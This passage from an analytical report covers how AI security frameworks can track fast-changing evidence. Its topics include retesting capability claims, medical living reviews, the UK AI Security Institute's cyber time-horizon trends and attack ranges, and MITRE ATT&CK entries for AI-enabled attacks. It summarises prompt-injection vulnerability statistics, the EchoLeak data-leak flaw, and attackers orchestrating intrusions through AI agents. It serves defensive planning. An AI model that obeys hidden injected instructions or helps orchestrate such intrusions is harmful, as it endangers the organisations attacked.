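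One genuine success refutes a claim that a model cannot do something, but failures never fully confirm it. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of no success in 20 attempts is (1 − *p*)^20, which is still about 5 percent when *p* is 14 percent. Twenty failures in a row are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about one in seven, which is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Poor elicitation also produces failures, so a team learns little from them if it hasn't given the model good tools and enough computing time.

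Iacono's suggested triggers are a major new model in the same family, the retirement of the tested model, a material change in its tools or routing, or a date fixed in advance. The first suits a paper's authors better than a security framework. For claims about attacks, a framework's trigger should be a major new model from any developer, including those that make open models.

Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it, so new results can only be compared with the old written record. Any difference might come from the new model or from changes in the test software. Owners can prepare for this by saving the test scripts and the result of each test case, and by running the old and new models side by side while both are available. They can also include an open model in the original test and keep a copy of its files.

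Published retests are rare. Only three of the 40 records in Iacono's audit clearly reran part of their evaluation on a successor model, and one more added a newer model without presenting it as an update. Iacono wants authors to publish retest results whether the original conclusion weakened, reversed or stayed the same. It is also unknown how well a small retest predicts the result of a full rerun. Cost and this uncertainty are both reasons to retest selectively. A retest is worth paying for only if a possible result would change a control, a deadline or a threshold in the framework. A result that would force an expensive change justifies a larger test before anyone acts on it.

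### A worked example

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on AI agents and defences against them. Someone updating a framework needs to treat the survey's claims differently from one another, rather than citing it as a single source.

| Claim in the survey | Type | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 94.4 percent of leading agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, 83.3 percent to backdoors in retrieved material, and 100 percent to abuse of trust between agents | Current capability or ranking | Retest |
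| The coding agent Devin solves 13.86 percent of software tasks, against 1.96 percent for earlier systems | Current capability or ranking | Drop |
| An infected email could make Microsoft Copilot leak data without any action by the user (the EchoLeak flaw) | Behaviour of a deployed system | Date |
| OpenAI's Operator agent could collect personal data and automate the testing of stolen passwords | Behaviour of a deployed system | Retest on a current agent |
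| Agents can follow instructions that an attacker hides in web pages, databases or other outside material | Mechanism | Keep |
| Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 50 percent of the time against eight defences | Mechanism, with a score attached | Keep the pattern, date the number |
| At some US manufacturers, AI recommends purchases and the operator only has to accept | Effect on people and institutions | Keep as an example |

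The 94.4 percent figure is the most tempting to quote and needs the most checking. The survey took it from a study by Lupinacci and colleagues, and the sentence citing it describes the systems tested only as "state-of-the-art LLM agents". All three percentages fit a sample of 18, with 17, 15 and 18 systems failing. If that is the sample size, each system accounts for more than five percentage points. The owner should get the model names from the original study, then run a few of its attacks on the agents the framework's users have today. Until then, the owner can write in the entry that most agents in one 2025 test were vulnerable.

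The Devin figure can be removed because it no longer describes coding agents and no security decision depends on it. The EchoLeak entry should stay because it is a documented example of what can go wrong, listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. But Microsoft can change Copilot at any time, so the entry should describe what was possible in mid-2025 without implying that Copilot still leaks data this way.

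Hidden instructions deserve a permanent place in the framework because they exploit agents' ability to read outside material and act on it, which agents need to be useful. Better models may resist the attack more often, so it is worth retesting a few typical cases each year, but dropping the technique after one good result would be a large risk. The eight defences support the more general rule that a defence tested only against a fixed set of attacks needs retesting, because attackers can study it and design new attacks to get around it.

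The purchasing example shows that some companies have reduced the human role to a simple decision to accept or reject, which matters to anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. It includes no measurements, so it can't show how common this is or how carefully the operators check.

Sorting these seven claims takes perhaps an hour, and two of them lead to a new test. The survey covers many more attacks, so a large framework would need someone to do this work regularly. People in medicine have tried to organise this kind of regular review.

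### Living reviews in medicine

A systematic review collects and assesses all the studies on one question. Researchers proposed the living systematic review in 2014 for questions where the evidence changes quickly. The review team keeps searching for new studies and adds them as they appear. *New horizons in evidence synthesis for older adults* cautions that the benefits may not always justify the resources, so medicine sets conditions for starting one. According to *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, the question should matter a great deal to policymakers, the existing evidence should be uncertain, and studies that could change how certain it is should be likely to appear.

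A framework's account of what AI agents can do in an attack meets all three conditions, but its advice on locking the server room fails at least the last two. So it makes sense to update a few parts of a framework continually and review the rest on an ordinary schedule.

The same paper recommends deciding at the start how often to search, what will prompt a full update, when to stop and how to tell users about new evidence. Its team searched 30 times and updated the review three times. Searching often but republishing rarely also answers the objection that frequent updates let in weak evidence. In *Interventions for myopia control in children*, a living review of treatments for short-sightedness, the reviewers extract data from new studies and assess their risk of bias. They republish only when the accumulated evidence changes a finding or their confidence in it, and each year they reconsider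 whether it should remain a living review. People maintaining a security framework could likewise log a surprising preprint at once but leave their recommendations unchanged until a second source or a retest supports its findings.

Most teams find it hard to keep their reviews updated. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined 25 living reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews. By June 2023, 13 had received no updates, eight had received one, and only four had received more than one. Teams had promised to update six of the reviews every four to six months, and kept to that schedule for one.

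De Silva and colleagues were able to compare 16 of the reviews with a list of trials maintained for Australia's COVID-19 guidelines. The reviews had left out 119 of the 241 relevant trials. Sixty-nine of the missing trials came out after the latest version of the review. Another 49 came out while a finished version was waiting for publication, so even a team that updated its review on time would have missed them. That wait had grown much longer over time. Cochrane published within three months 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, but none of the 13 submitted later.

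In interviews, six authors named editorial delays, lost funding, fading commitment and the work of screening search results as the causes. Most of them believed that their conclusions still held, and the missing trials do not prove that the reviews were wrong. But of the 12 reviews that were updated, six reported a changed conclusion, two reported no change and four did not report whether it had changed.

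One author complained, "We do not need further updates, but there is no way to show that," and security frameworks have the same problem. A reader who sees a two-year-old date cannot tell whether the page has been neglected or was checked last week and found correct. Framework maintainers can fix this by showing when each entry was last changed and when it was last checked.

### The International AI Safety Report's Key Updates

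The closest equivalent in AI is the International AI Safety Report, a summary of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks that governments requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition was finalised in late 2024 and came out in January 2025. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, then decided that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year, so the team started issuing Key Updates, shorter reports on the most important developments between full editions.

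The first key update to the International AI Safety Report came out on 15 October 2025, nine months after the full report (Australian Department of Industry, *First key update*, 2025). It was prompted mainly by a change in how developers improved their models. Instead of relying on larger models, they had begun to train models to reason step by step and to give them more computing power while answering. In the update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) raised the estimate of what agents could do alone. Within a year, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours. They also reported that several developers had released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

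The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed on 25 November and covered safeguards. It reported that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. Developers' own figures showed prompt injection becoming less successful, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. This figure can't simply replace the 94.4 percent in the survey by Chhabra and colleagues, because the survey measured the share of agents that were vulnerable, while the newer figure is the share of attacks that worked within ten attempts. An agent that resists nine attacks out of ten would still count as vulnerable in the survey.

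Each update covered one group of topics and left the rest of the January report unchanged, which made it possible to publish the second just 41 days after the first. The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared in February and narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It is unclear whether that pace has lasted. In June 2026, the Australian department's page still described the *Second key update* (2025) as the second of two.

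Fast updates have to rely on company announcements and preprints, which is a weakness. The First Key Update's reference list therefore uses an asterisk to mark every source published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. Framework owners could easily do the same. Bengio and colleagues also qualify the good results they report. They note that the best models solved over 60 percent of SWE-bench Verified, but that one analysis found up to 35 percent word-for-word overlap between models' output and the benchmark's problems, a sign that the models had memorised some of them.

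Interim updates can also go out of date. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems still had significant weaknesses in carrying out full attacks without human guidance, and that people working with AI were the main near-term threat. By December 2026, the UK institute's test on a simulated company network had made that statement out of date. It was a capability claim, which is the type that ages fastest of the four, and a framework that copied it without the date would now falsely reassure its readers.

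## Tracking what AI can do in cyberattacks

To judge how soon a statement about AI's hacking ability will be out of date, a framework's maintainer needs a measure that works across several generations of models. One such measure is the cyber time horizon, the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. A model with a one-hour horizon at 80 percent succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take an expert an hour. The model itself may take more or less than an hour.

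### How AISI makes its estimates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts with self-contained hacking tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The skills tested include reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking web applications. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, human experts were timed doing more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take.

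Each model then attempts the tasks with simple supporting software and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

METR, a research non-profit that developed this approach for software tasks, describes the decline with a logistic curve. In simplified form, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

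p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the horizon at 50 percent and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the probability to be 80 percent, (*t*/*h*)^*b* has to equal 1/4. If *b* is 1, the 80 percent horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, and two reports on the same model could differ fourfold just because they chose different success rates. The growth rate is less sensitive to that choice. If *b* stays the same from model to model, both horizons double equally fast, and in November 2025 AISI did get the same doubling time at 50 and 80 percent.

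AISI finds the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. It calls the curve an imperfect model and warns against treating it as a prediction.

### From eight months to less than five

In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published the first public figure, a doubling time of roughly eight months for some cyber tasks, in its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on one unusual release.

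Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed far above both curves. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each rated at more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it gave no new doubling time to replace the 4.7 months.

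AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts in April and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished it in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The later Mythos version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

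The improvement from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because chance would split nine successes between two equally good versions at least that unevenly in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. The first completion of Cooling Tower is more informative, because it shows that a model can complete the attack. Neither change came with a new model name, so a maintainer who checks for new results only when a developer announces a new model could miss changes like these.

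Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate using METR's method. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts and measured horizons on 291 tasks, at 50 percent success and with two million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached about three hours. This result can't be compared with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to measure progress, because the success rate, tasks and token limit all differ.

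The endpoints of the longer Lyptus trend give a rough check on it. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to about three hours for the models of February 2026. That is a 360-fold increase, or about 8.5 doublings in 84 months, which gives 9.9 months per doubling. This seven-year average includes the slow early years, so the doubling time since 2024 is more useful for current planning. It is a month longer than AISI's February estimate, a small difference given how much the two methods differ. METR's doubling time for software tasks, 4.2 months since late 2024 by AISI's calculation, is also similar.

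### Growth during a publication delay

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows during a delay by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

with both times in months. The median journal article in Iacono's small audit appeared 13 months after the release of the newest model it tested. With a doubling time of eight months, the frontier's horizon would grow by 2^(13/8), or about 3 times, during those 13 months. With 4.7 months, it would grow by 2^(13/4.7), or about 7 times.

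| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | Lyptus, since 2019 | 2.5 times |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 3.1 times |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, since 2024 | 4.9 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 6.8 times |
| 4 months | UK ministers' letter, April 2026 | 9.5 times |

The last row shows the effect of repeating a number loosely. In a letter to businesses, covered in Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, ministers wrote that AI cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months. AISI's estimate at the time was closer to five months. The ministers may have been allowing for Mythos Preview, which AISI had just tested. Still, a framework that copied their figure would overstate growth over 13 months by about 40 percent relative to AISI's trend.

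All these factors describe the length of tasks, so a sevenfold increase doesn't make an organisation seven times as likely to suffer an attack, or an attack seven times as costly. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker needs. Risk also depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, how many people want to attack, and what the defenders do, and defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. Nor does risk rise smoothly with the horizon. If taking over a certain kind of network requires 20 hours of expert work, an increase in the horizon from 10 minutes to 70 may make little difference to that network, while an increase from 10 hours to 25 could make a large one. Risk can also grow while the horizon stays the same, as the autumn attacks in Britain became faster and more persistent without any new attack capability.

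### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can measure progress only while models still fail some of it. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six, so AISI could not tell where its success rate would start to fall, and the upper limit of its estimated horizon became very uncertain. A different set of six long tasks might have given a noticeably different estimate, and few human experts had done the six that AISI used. Without the token limit, AISI could not calculate horizons for the latest models.

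A test can also hide a large improvement when models already score near its maximum. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 percent of attempts at the company's short network attack tasks, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on AISI's harder Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

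A perfect score may also mean that the answers were in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *path to astra* explains that the company worried the test's material might have been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, confirming an improvement that the original score could not have established. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

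A maintainer can tell from published results that a test has become too easy for current models if the best ones score above about 90 percent, successive models get almost the same score, or the margin of error extends much further up than down. The maintainer should then record the result as "at least" the measured value and look for a harder test.

### How much the token budget matters

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable over time but lowers their scores. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens to break into Zero Energy, about 29 times that limit.

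Older AI models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer test runs mostly added cost and testers had little reason to allow them. AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true by giving models from before and during November 2025 much larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. They also let the models condense their earlier work so that a long history would fit in a limited working memory. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

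The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 57 percent would take another five doublings, to 1.6 billion tokens. Testing with a small budget can therefore make a model look harmless, but finding the most it can do can be very expensive.

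Lyptus found a similar effect when it gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, which raised the model's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, that gain equals ten months of progress. Someone who compared a 2025 result at two million tokens with a 2026 result at ten million could easily think that AI had become more capable when it had only been given more tokens.

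Irregular suggests choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose attempts costing $2 each succeed one time in 50, so a success costs $100. If $10 attempts succeed one time in four, a success costs $40, and if $60 attempts succeed one time in three, it costs $180. The budget with the lowest cost per success, $10 per attempt in this example, is sensible for an attacker who pays for every attempt and can choose among targets. An attacker set on one target might pay more, so a framework for high-value systems shouldn't assume that attackers stop at that budget.

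Individual attempts are still cheap. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, although testing many tasks several times adds up. The finding is also limited because AISI and Irregular could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the supporting software, and METR's results suggest that some software tasks don't benefit in the same way. A maintainer who finds a low success rate should check whether the rate was still rising when the budget ran out. If the source doesn't give the budget, a failure can't support a claim that AI is unable to do the task.

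### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. It imitates a company with valuable research and has separate account systems for business, administration and research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on each computer. AISI planted no route for the models to find. They started without login credentials and had to recover the scrambled password of the research department's main administrator account.

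In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, which would produce that result about 5 percent of the time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI describes this as a rapid advance since April.

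Several things made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. No person or AI system responded to the alarms. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the systems had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. An error in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will fix the router error in the next version and test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

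AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That is reasonable for the models' problem-solving, since better supporting software, larger budgets or a human helper could all improve the results. But it doesn't hold for their chances against a real company with a competent security team. On Irregular's tasks that involve evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, so the large improvement on Zero Energy came with almost none in evasion. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed in attacking fully hardened targets.

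Many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. A framework can cite the result as evidence that a network's design will not stop such a model for long if nobody is monitoring it, but it still needs separate evidence about how well defenders detect and stop one.

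### Trends read as forecasts

A doubling time describes how past models improved, and it may not predict how future ones will. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, so a 4.7-month doubling time would predict a horizon of about 48 minutes by mid-May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview was completing tasks rated at more than eight hours. The forecast would have been far too low even if Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat below the trend when it came out.

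AISI has also underestimated how quickly models would improve. It spent five months building its Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The first models to solve it did so before the end of the year, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. This fairly describes the data up to December 2026, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown in 2027.

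The trend is more useful for deciding how often to check than for predicting what a check will find. With a 4.7-month doubling time, the horizon grows almost sixfold between annual reviews but only about 1.6 times between quarterly ones. Haigh's simpler rule for organisations is to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and review it, though its list of valuable systems may still be correct.

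### What to record with each figure

Every entry based on AI evidence should include the model, dates and next check, but a capability figure needs more detail. An entry for GPT-6.2 Astra might look like the one below. The test dates come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and the other details were given earlier.

| What to record | Entry for Zero Energy |
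|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-6.2 Astra, before release |
| Dates | Tested 10–13 November 2026, published 1 December |
| Task | Recover the research administrator's scrambled password |
| Starting position | Access to internal systems, no login credentials |
| Result | 12 successes in 12 runs |
| Tokens, time and cost | Median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 |
| Safeguards | Off |
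| Defences | Automated protection on each computer; nobody responding to alarms |
| Room for improvement in the score | None, so later models need a harder test |
| Next check | AISI's revised range, or its first results for another developer's model |

The maintainer should add any limit on tokens or time, because readers can't tell from a successful run's usage when the testers would have stopped a failing one. For a time horizon, the entry should also include the success rate, the length of the longest task, and how many of the human completion times were measured rather than estimated. For a doubling time, it should include the dates of the earliest and latest models used to calculate it.

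The entry should record cost and time even when every run succeeds, because they can still show progress after the success rate reaches 100 percent. For example, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to do what GPT-6.2 Astra did for $168. The entry should also state whether it describes open or closed models, since AISI found that the best open model trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months.

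With those details recorded, the framework's text can be short: "In November 2026, an AI model with its safeguards off took over a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Nobody was defending the network."

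## Updating catalogues of attack techniques from real attacks

Tests like AISI's show what an AI model could do to a network, but a framework's maintainer needs reports of real attacks to find out what attackers do. Those reports must describe attacks consistently enough to be compared. MITRE's ATT&CK and, for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS provide a common vocabulary for these descriptions.

### How ATT&CK and ATLAS work

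The main part of ATT&CK is a large table called the Enterprise matrix. Each column is a tactic, a goal an attacker has at some stage, such as getting in, stealing passwords or staying hidden. The cells in a column are techniques for reaching that goal, and many have sub-techniques for specific variants. Phishing, for example, is technique T1566, and sending a malicious attachment is one of its sub-techniques. Rees warns in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* against reading the columns as a timeline, because attackers skip some and return to others. Separate matrices cover mobile phones and industrial control systems.

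ATT&CK also records who has used each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, version 20 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise matrix. Across all three matrices, it lists 182 attacker groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns (sets of related break-ins).

ATT&CK does well on the five-part test for a living framework. MITRE owns it, and ExecutiveBiz's *MITRE Launches ATT&CK Advisory Council* (2026) describes a new independent council that gives strategic guidance. The last three main releases, in October 2025, April 2026 and October 2026, each had a number and a list of changes, and individual entries have version numbers too. MITRE retires an entry by marking it "revoked", with a pointer to its replacement, or "deprecated" if it has no replacement.

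ATLAS has a similar structure, and its entries link to their ATT&CK equivalents where these exist. In MITRE's July 2026 data file, the entry for the Reconnaissance tactic was created on 24 January 2022 and last changed on 9 April 2025. The entry has no date for when it was last checked.

### From an attack to an entry

An attack on Mexican government bodies shows how long the process can take. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the attack in late February 2026. An unknown attacker had used Claude and GPT models for core parts of the work. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that the attack hit 11 government organisations and one municipal water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. At the utility, the AI identified a neighbouring industrial control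 environment without being told to look for one.

To catalogue a real attack, an analyst divides the account of it into separate actions, works out what the attacker wanted from each, and looks for a matching technique. If one matches, the analyst records the attack as another example of that technique. If none matches an action, the catalogue may need a new entry or a broader description of an existing one.

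MITRE added the Mexican breach as a campaign in version 20, on 13 October 2026, about seven and a half months after the discovery. Version 19 had come out in between. With two main releases a year, a report that is ready on a random date waits three months on average for the next release, compared with about two weeks if releases are monthly. Investigating the attack and writing the entry take additional time.

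### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

AI companies can see attacks that never become public, because some attackers ask the companies' models for help. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the attack methods they found to ATT&CK version 18. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

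Most of these attackers used AI to prepare for attacks. They used it to develop malware in 560 accounts (67 percent). In only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) did they use it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so an attacker with working malware but no known victim could score zero. Adding them gives that attacker a score above zero. The drawback is that the score only measures how worrying the misuse is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

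The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two halves, that rise is far too large to be due to chance. There are other reasons to be careful with it, though.

All the data come from Anthropic, so they omit attackers who used other models and those Anthropic didn't catch. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the percentages don't describe all banned accounts, and the sample can't show whether the number of attackers is growing. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic also designed the risk score, which seems to give extra weight to activities such as lateral movement. If so, it is less surprising that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account.

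IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's summary, which emphasises a shift towards activity inside compromised networks. The full study supports this only in part. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent, but attackers used AI heavily in the early stages and lightly in the later ones, and that pattern stayed stable all year. Framework maintainers can rely on the study for the kinds of help attackers ask for, but they shouldn't quote the 56 percent figure as the share of AI-assisted attackers who are dangerous.

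### The campaign that looked ordinary

All 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category. Guru and colleagues still concluded, mainly from one espionage campaign, that ATT&CK was missing something important.

Anthropic reported the campaign in November 2025 and calls the attacker GTG-1002. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let the model carry out many stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Anthropic calls this orchestration. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more techniques.

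A list of those 30 techniques would look the same if people had done all the work by hand, because ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI system that links the stages of an attack, changes course by itself or acts without human intervention.

This gap is hard to measure because the study counted only behaviour that matched existing identifiers, and orchestration had none. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the other 831 accounts used orchestration, and the argument for a new category depends heavily on GTG-1002.

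In the autumn, more evidence came from outside the AI companies' account data. The security company TrendAI analysed three sets of servers that attackers had used, mainly against Japanese organisations. In one case, according to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), the attacker used 44 AI agents to divide up the work, from reconnaissance to writing reports on each target. The agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses during a short period in October. TrendAI confirmed serious compromises in only some cases and found no evidence that the attackers had got into most of the targets.

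Google's threat researchers reported something similar on 16 November. According to AndreyEx's *Google предупреждает* (2026), they had found, for the first time, infrastructure that searched for flaws and tried to exploit them with no human operator at some stages. They expected complex, fully autonomous attacks in about six months. If MITRE keeps to its spring and autumn schedule, it will publish one more main release before then.

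### What version 20 added

Version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK had already begun to cover attackers' use of AI. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* counts two new AI-enabled techniques. Judging by their ID numbers, these are probably Query Public AI Services (T1682) and Generate Content (T1683), neither of which covers orchestration. Hermes Codex, an independent analysis, notes that version 19 also added campaigns in which attackers used AI in live operations.

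When Guru and colleagues published in June, Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover such behaviour. Version 20 of ATT&CK followed four months later, adding five techniques and four sub-techniques to the Enterprise matrix and removing none. Rees marks seven of the nine new entries in the matrix, and 三村 (2026) describes the other two in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*.

| Addition | What the attacker wants |
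|---|---|
| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | To make an AI system obey instructions typed into it |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | To make an AI system obey instructions hidden in outside material |
| Data theft through AI agents | To get information out |
| Theft of app-specific passwords | To get around multi-factor login |
| Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696) and its two sub-techniques | To stay hidden |
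| A new sub-technique of Stage Capabilities | To put resources in place before an attack |
| A new sub-technique of Disable or Modify Tools | To interfere with security tools |

The first three entries clearly involve AI, and they fill a gap for organisations that run AI assistants. But a prompt injection entry describes an attack on an AI system, whereas in orchestration an attacker uses AI to run the attack. Eleven months after Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 campaign, ATT&CK still had no identifier for the AI orchestration that had made it unusual. Readers can learn from the Mexican campaign entry that AI assisted that attack, but they can't search the techniques for every attack that an AI system directed.

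### Does orchestration need an identifier?

There is a good argument for leaving attackers' use of AI out of ATT&CK. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE catalogues behaviour and not tools, and AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. A defender reading a log sees a stolen password being used, whether a person or an AI model directed the attack.

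In TrendAI's third case, the researchers were fairly confident from the style of the scripts that the attacker had written them with AI, but they found no direct evidence, even though they were examining the attacker's own server. A victim with only its own logs would usually know less. If MITRE created a technique called "AI orchestration", many analysts would have to guess whether to apply it.

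However, orchestration affects how defenders should prepare. TrendAI found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as old systems and default passwords, and that the main change was their ability to work on many targets in parallel and keep going. A defence that depends on an analyst reading alerts the next morning may be good enough against one person but too slow against 44 agents, and a list of techniques does not show that difference.

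Orchestration therefore seems to fit better as a property of a campaign than as another technique. Guru and colleagues propose something similar, asking for cross-cutting categories that describe how an attacker links techniques. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense already has a tool, Attack Flow, that turns evidence from an incident into a connected sequence (the Center's *Blog Posts* has a short description). The sequence shows the order of events, but not necessarily who chose them.

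A framework's maintainer can add the missing information without waiting for MITRE. Each recorded attack needs a field for who chose the next step: a person, an AI system with human approval, an AI system alone, or unknown. The answer will probably be "unknown" most often, which is better than a guess. A second field can give the evidence for the answer, such as the attacker's server or an AI company's records, and a third can give the number of targets attacked at once.

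### Monthly releases and maturity labels

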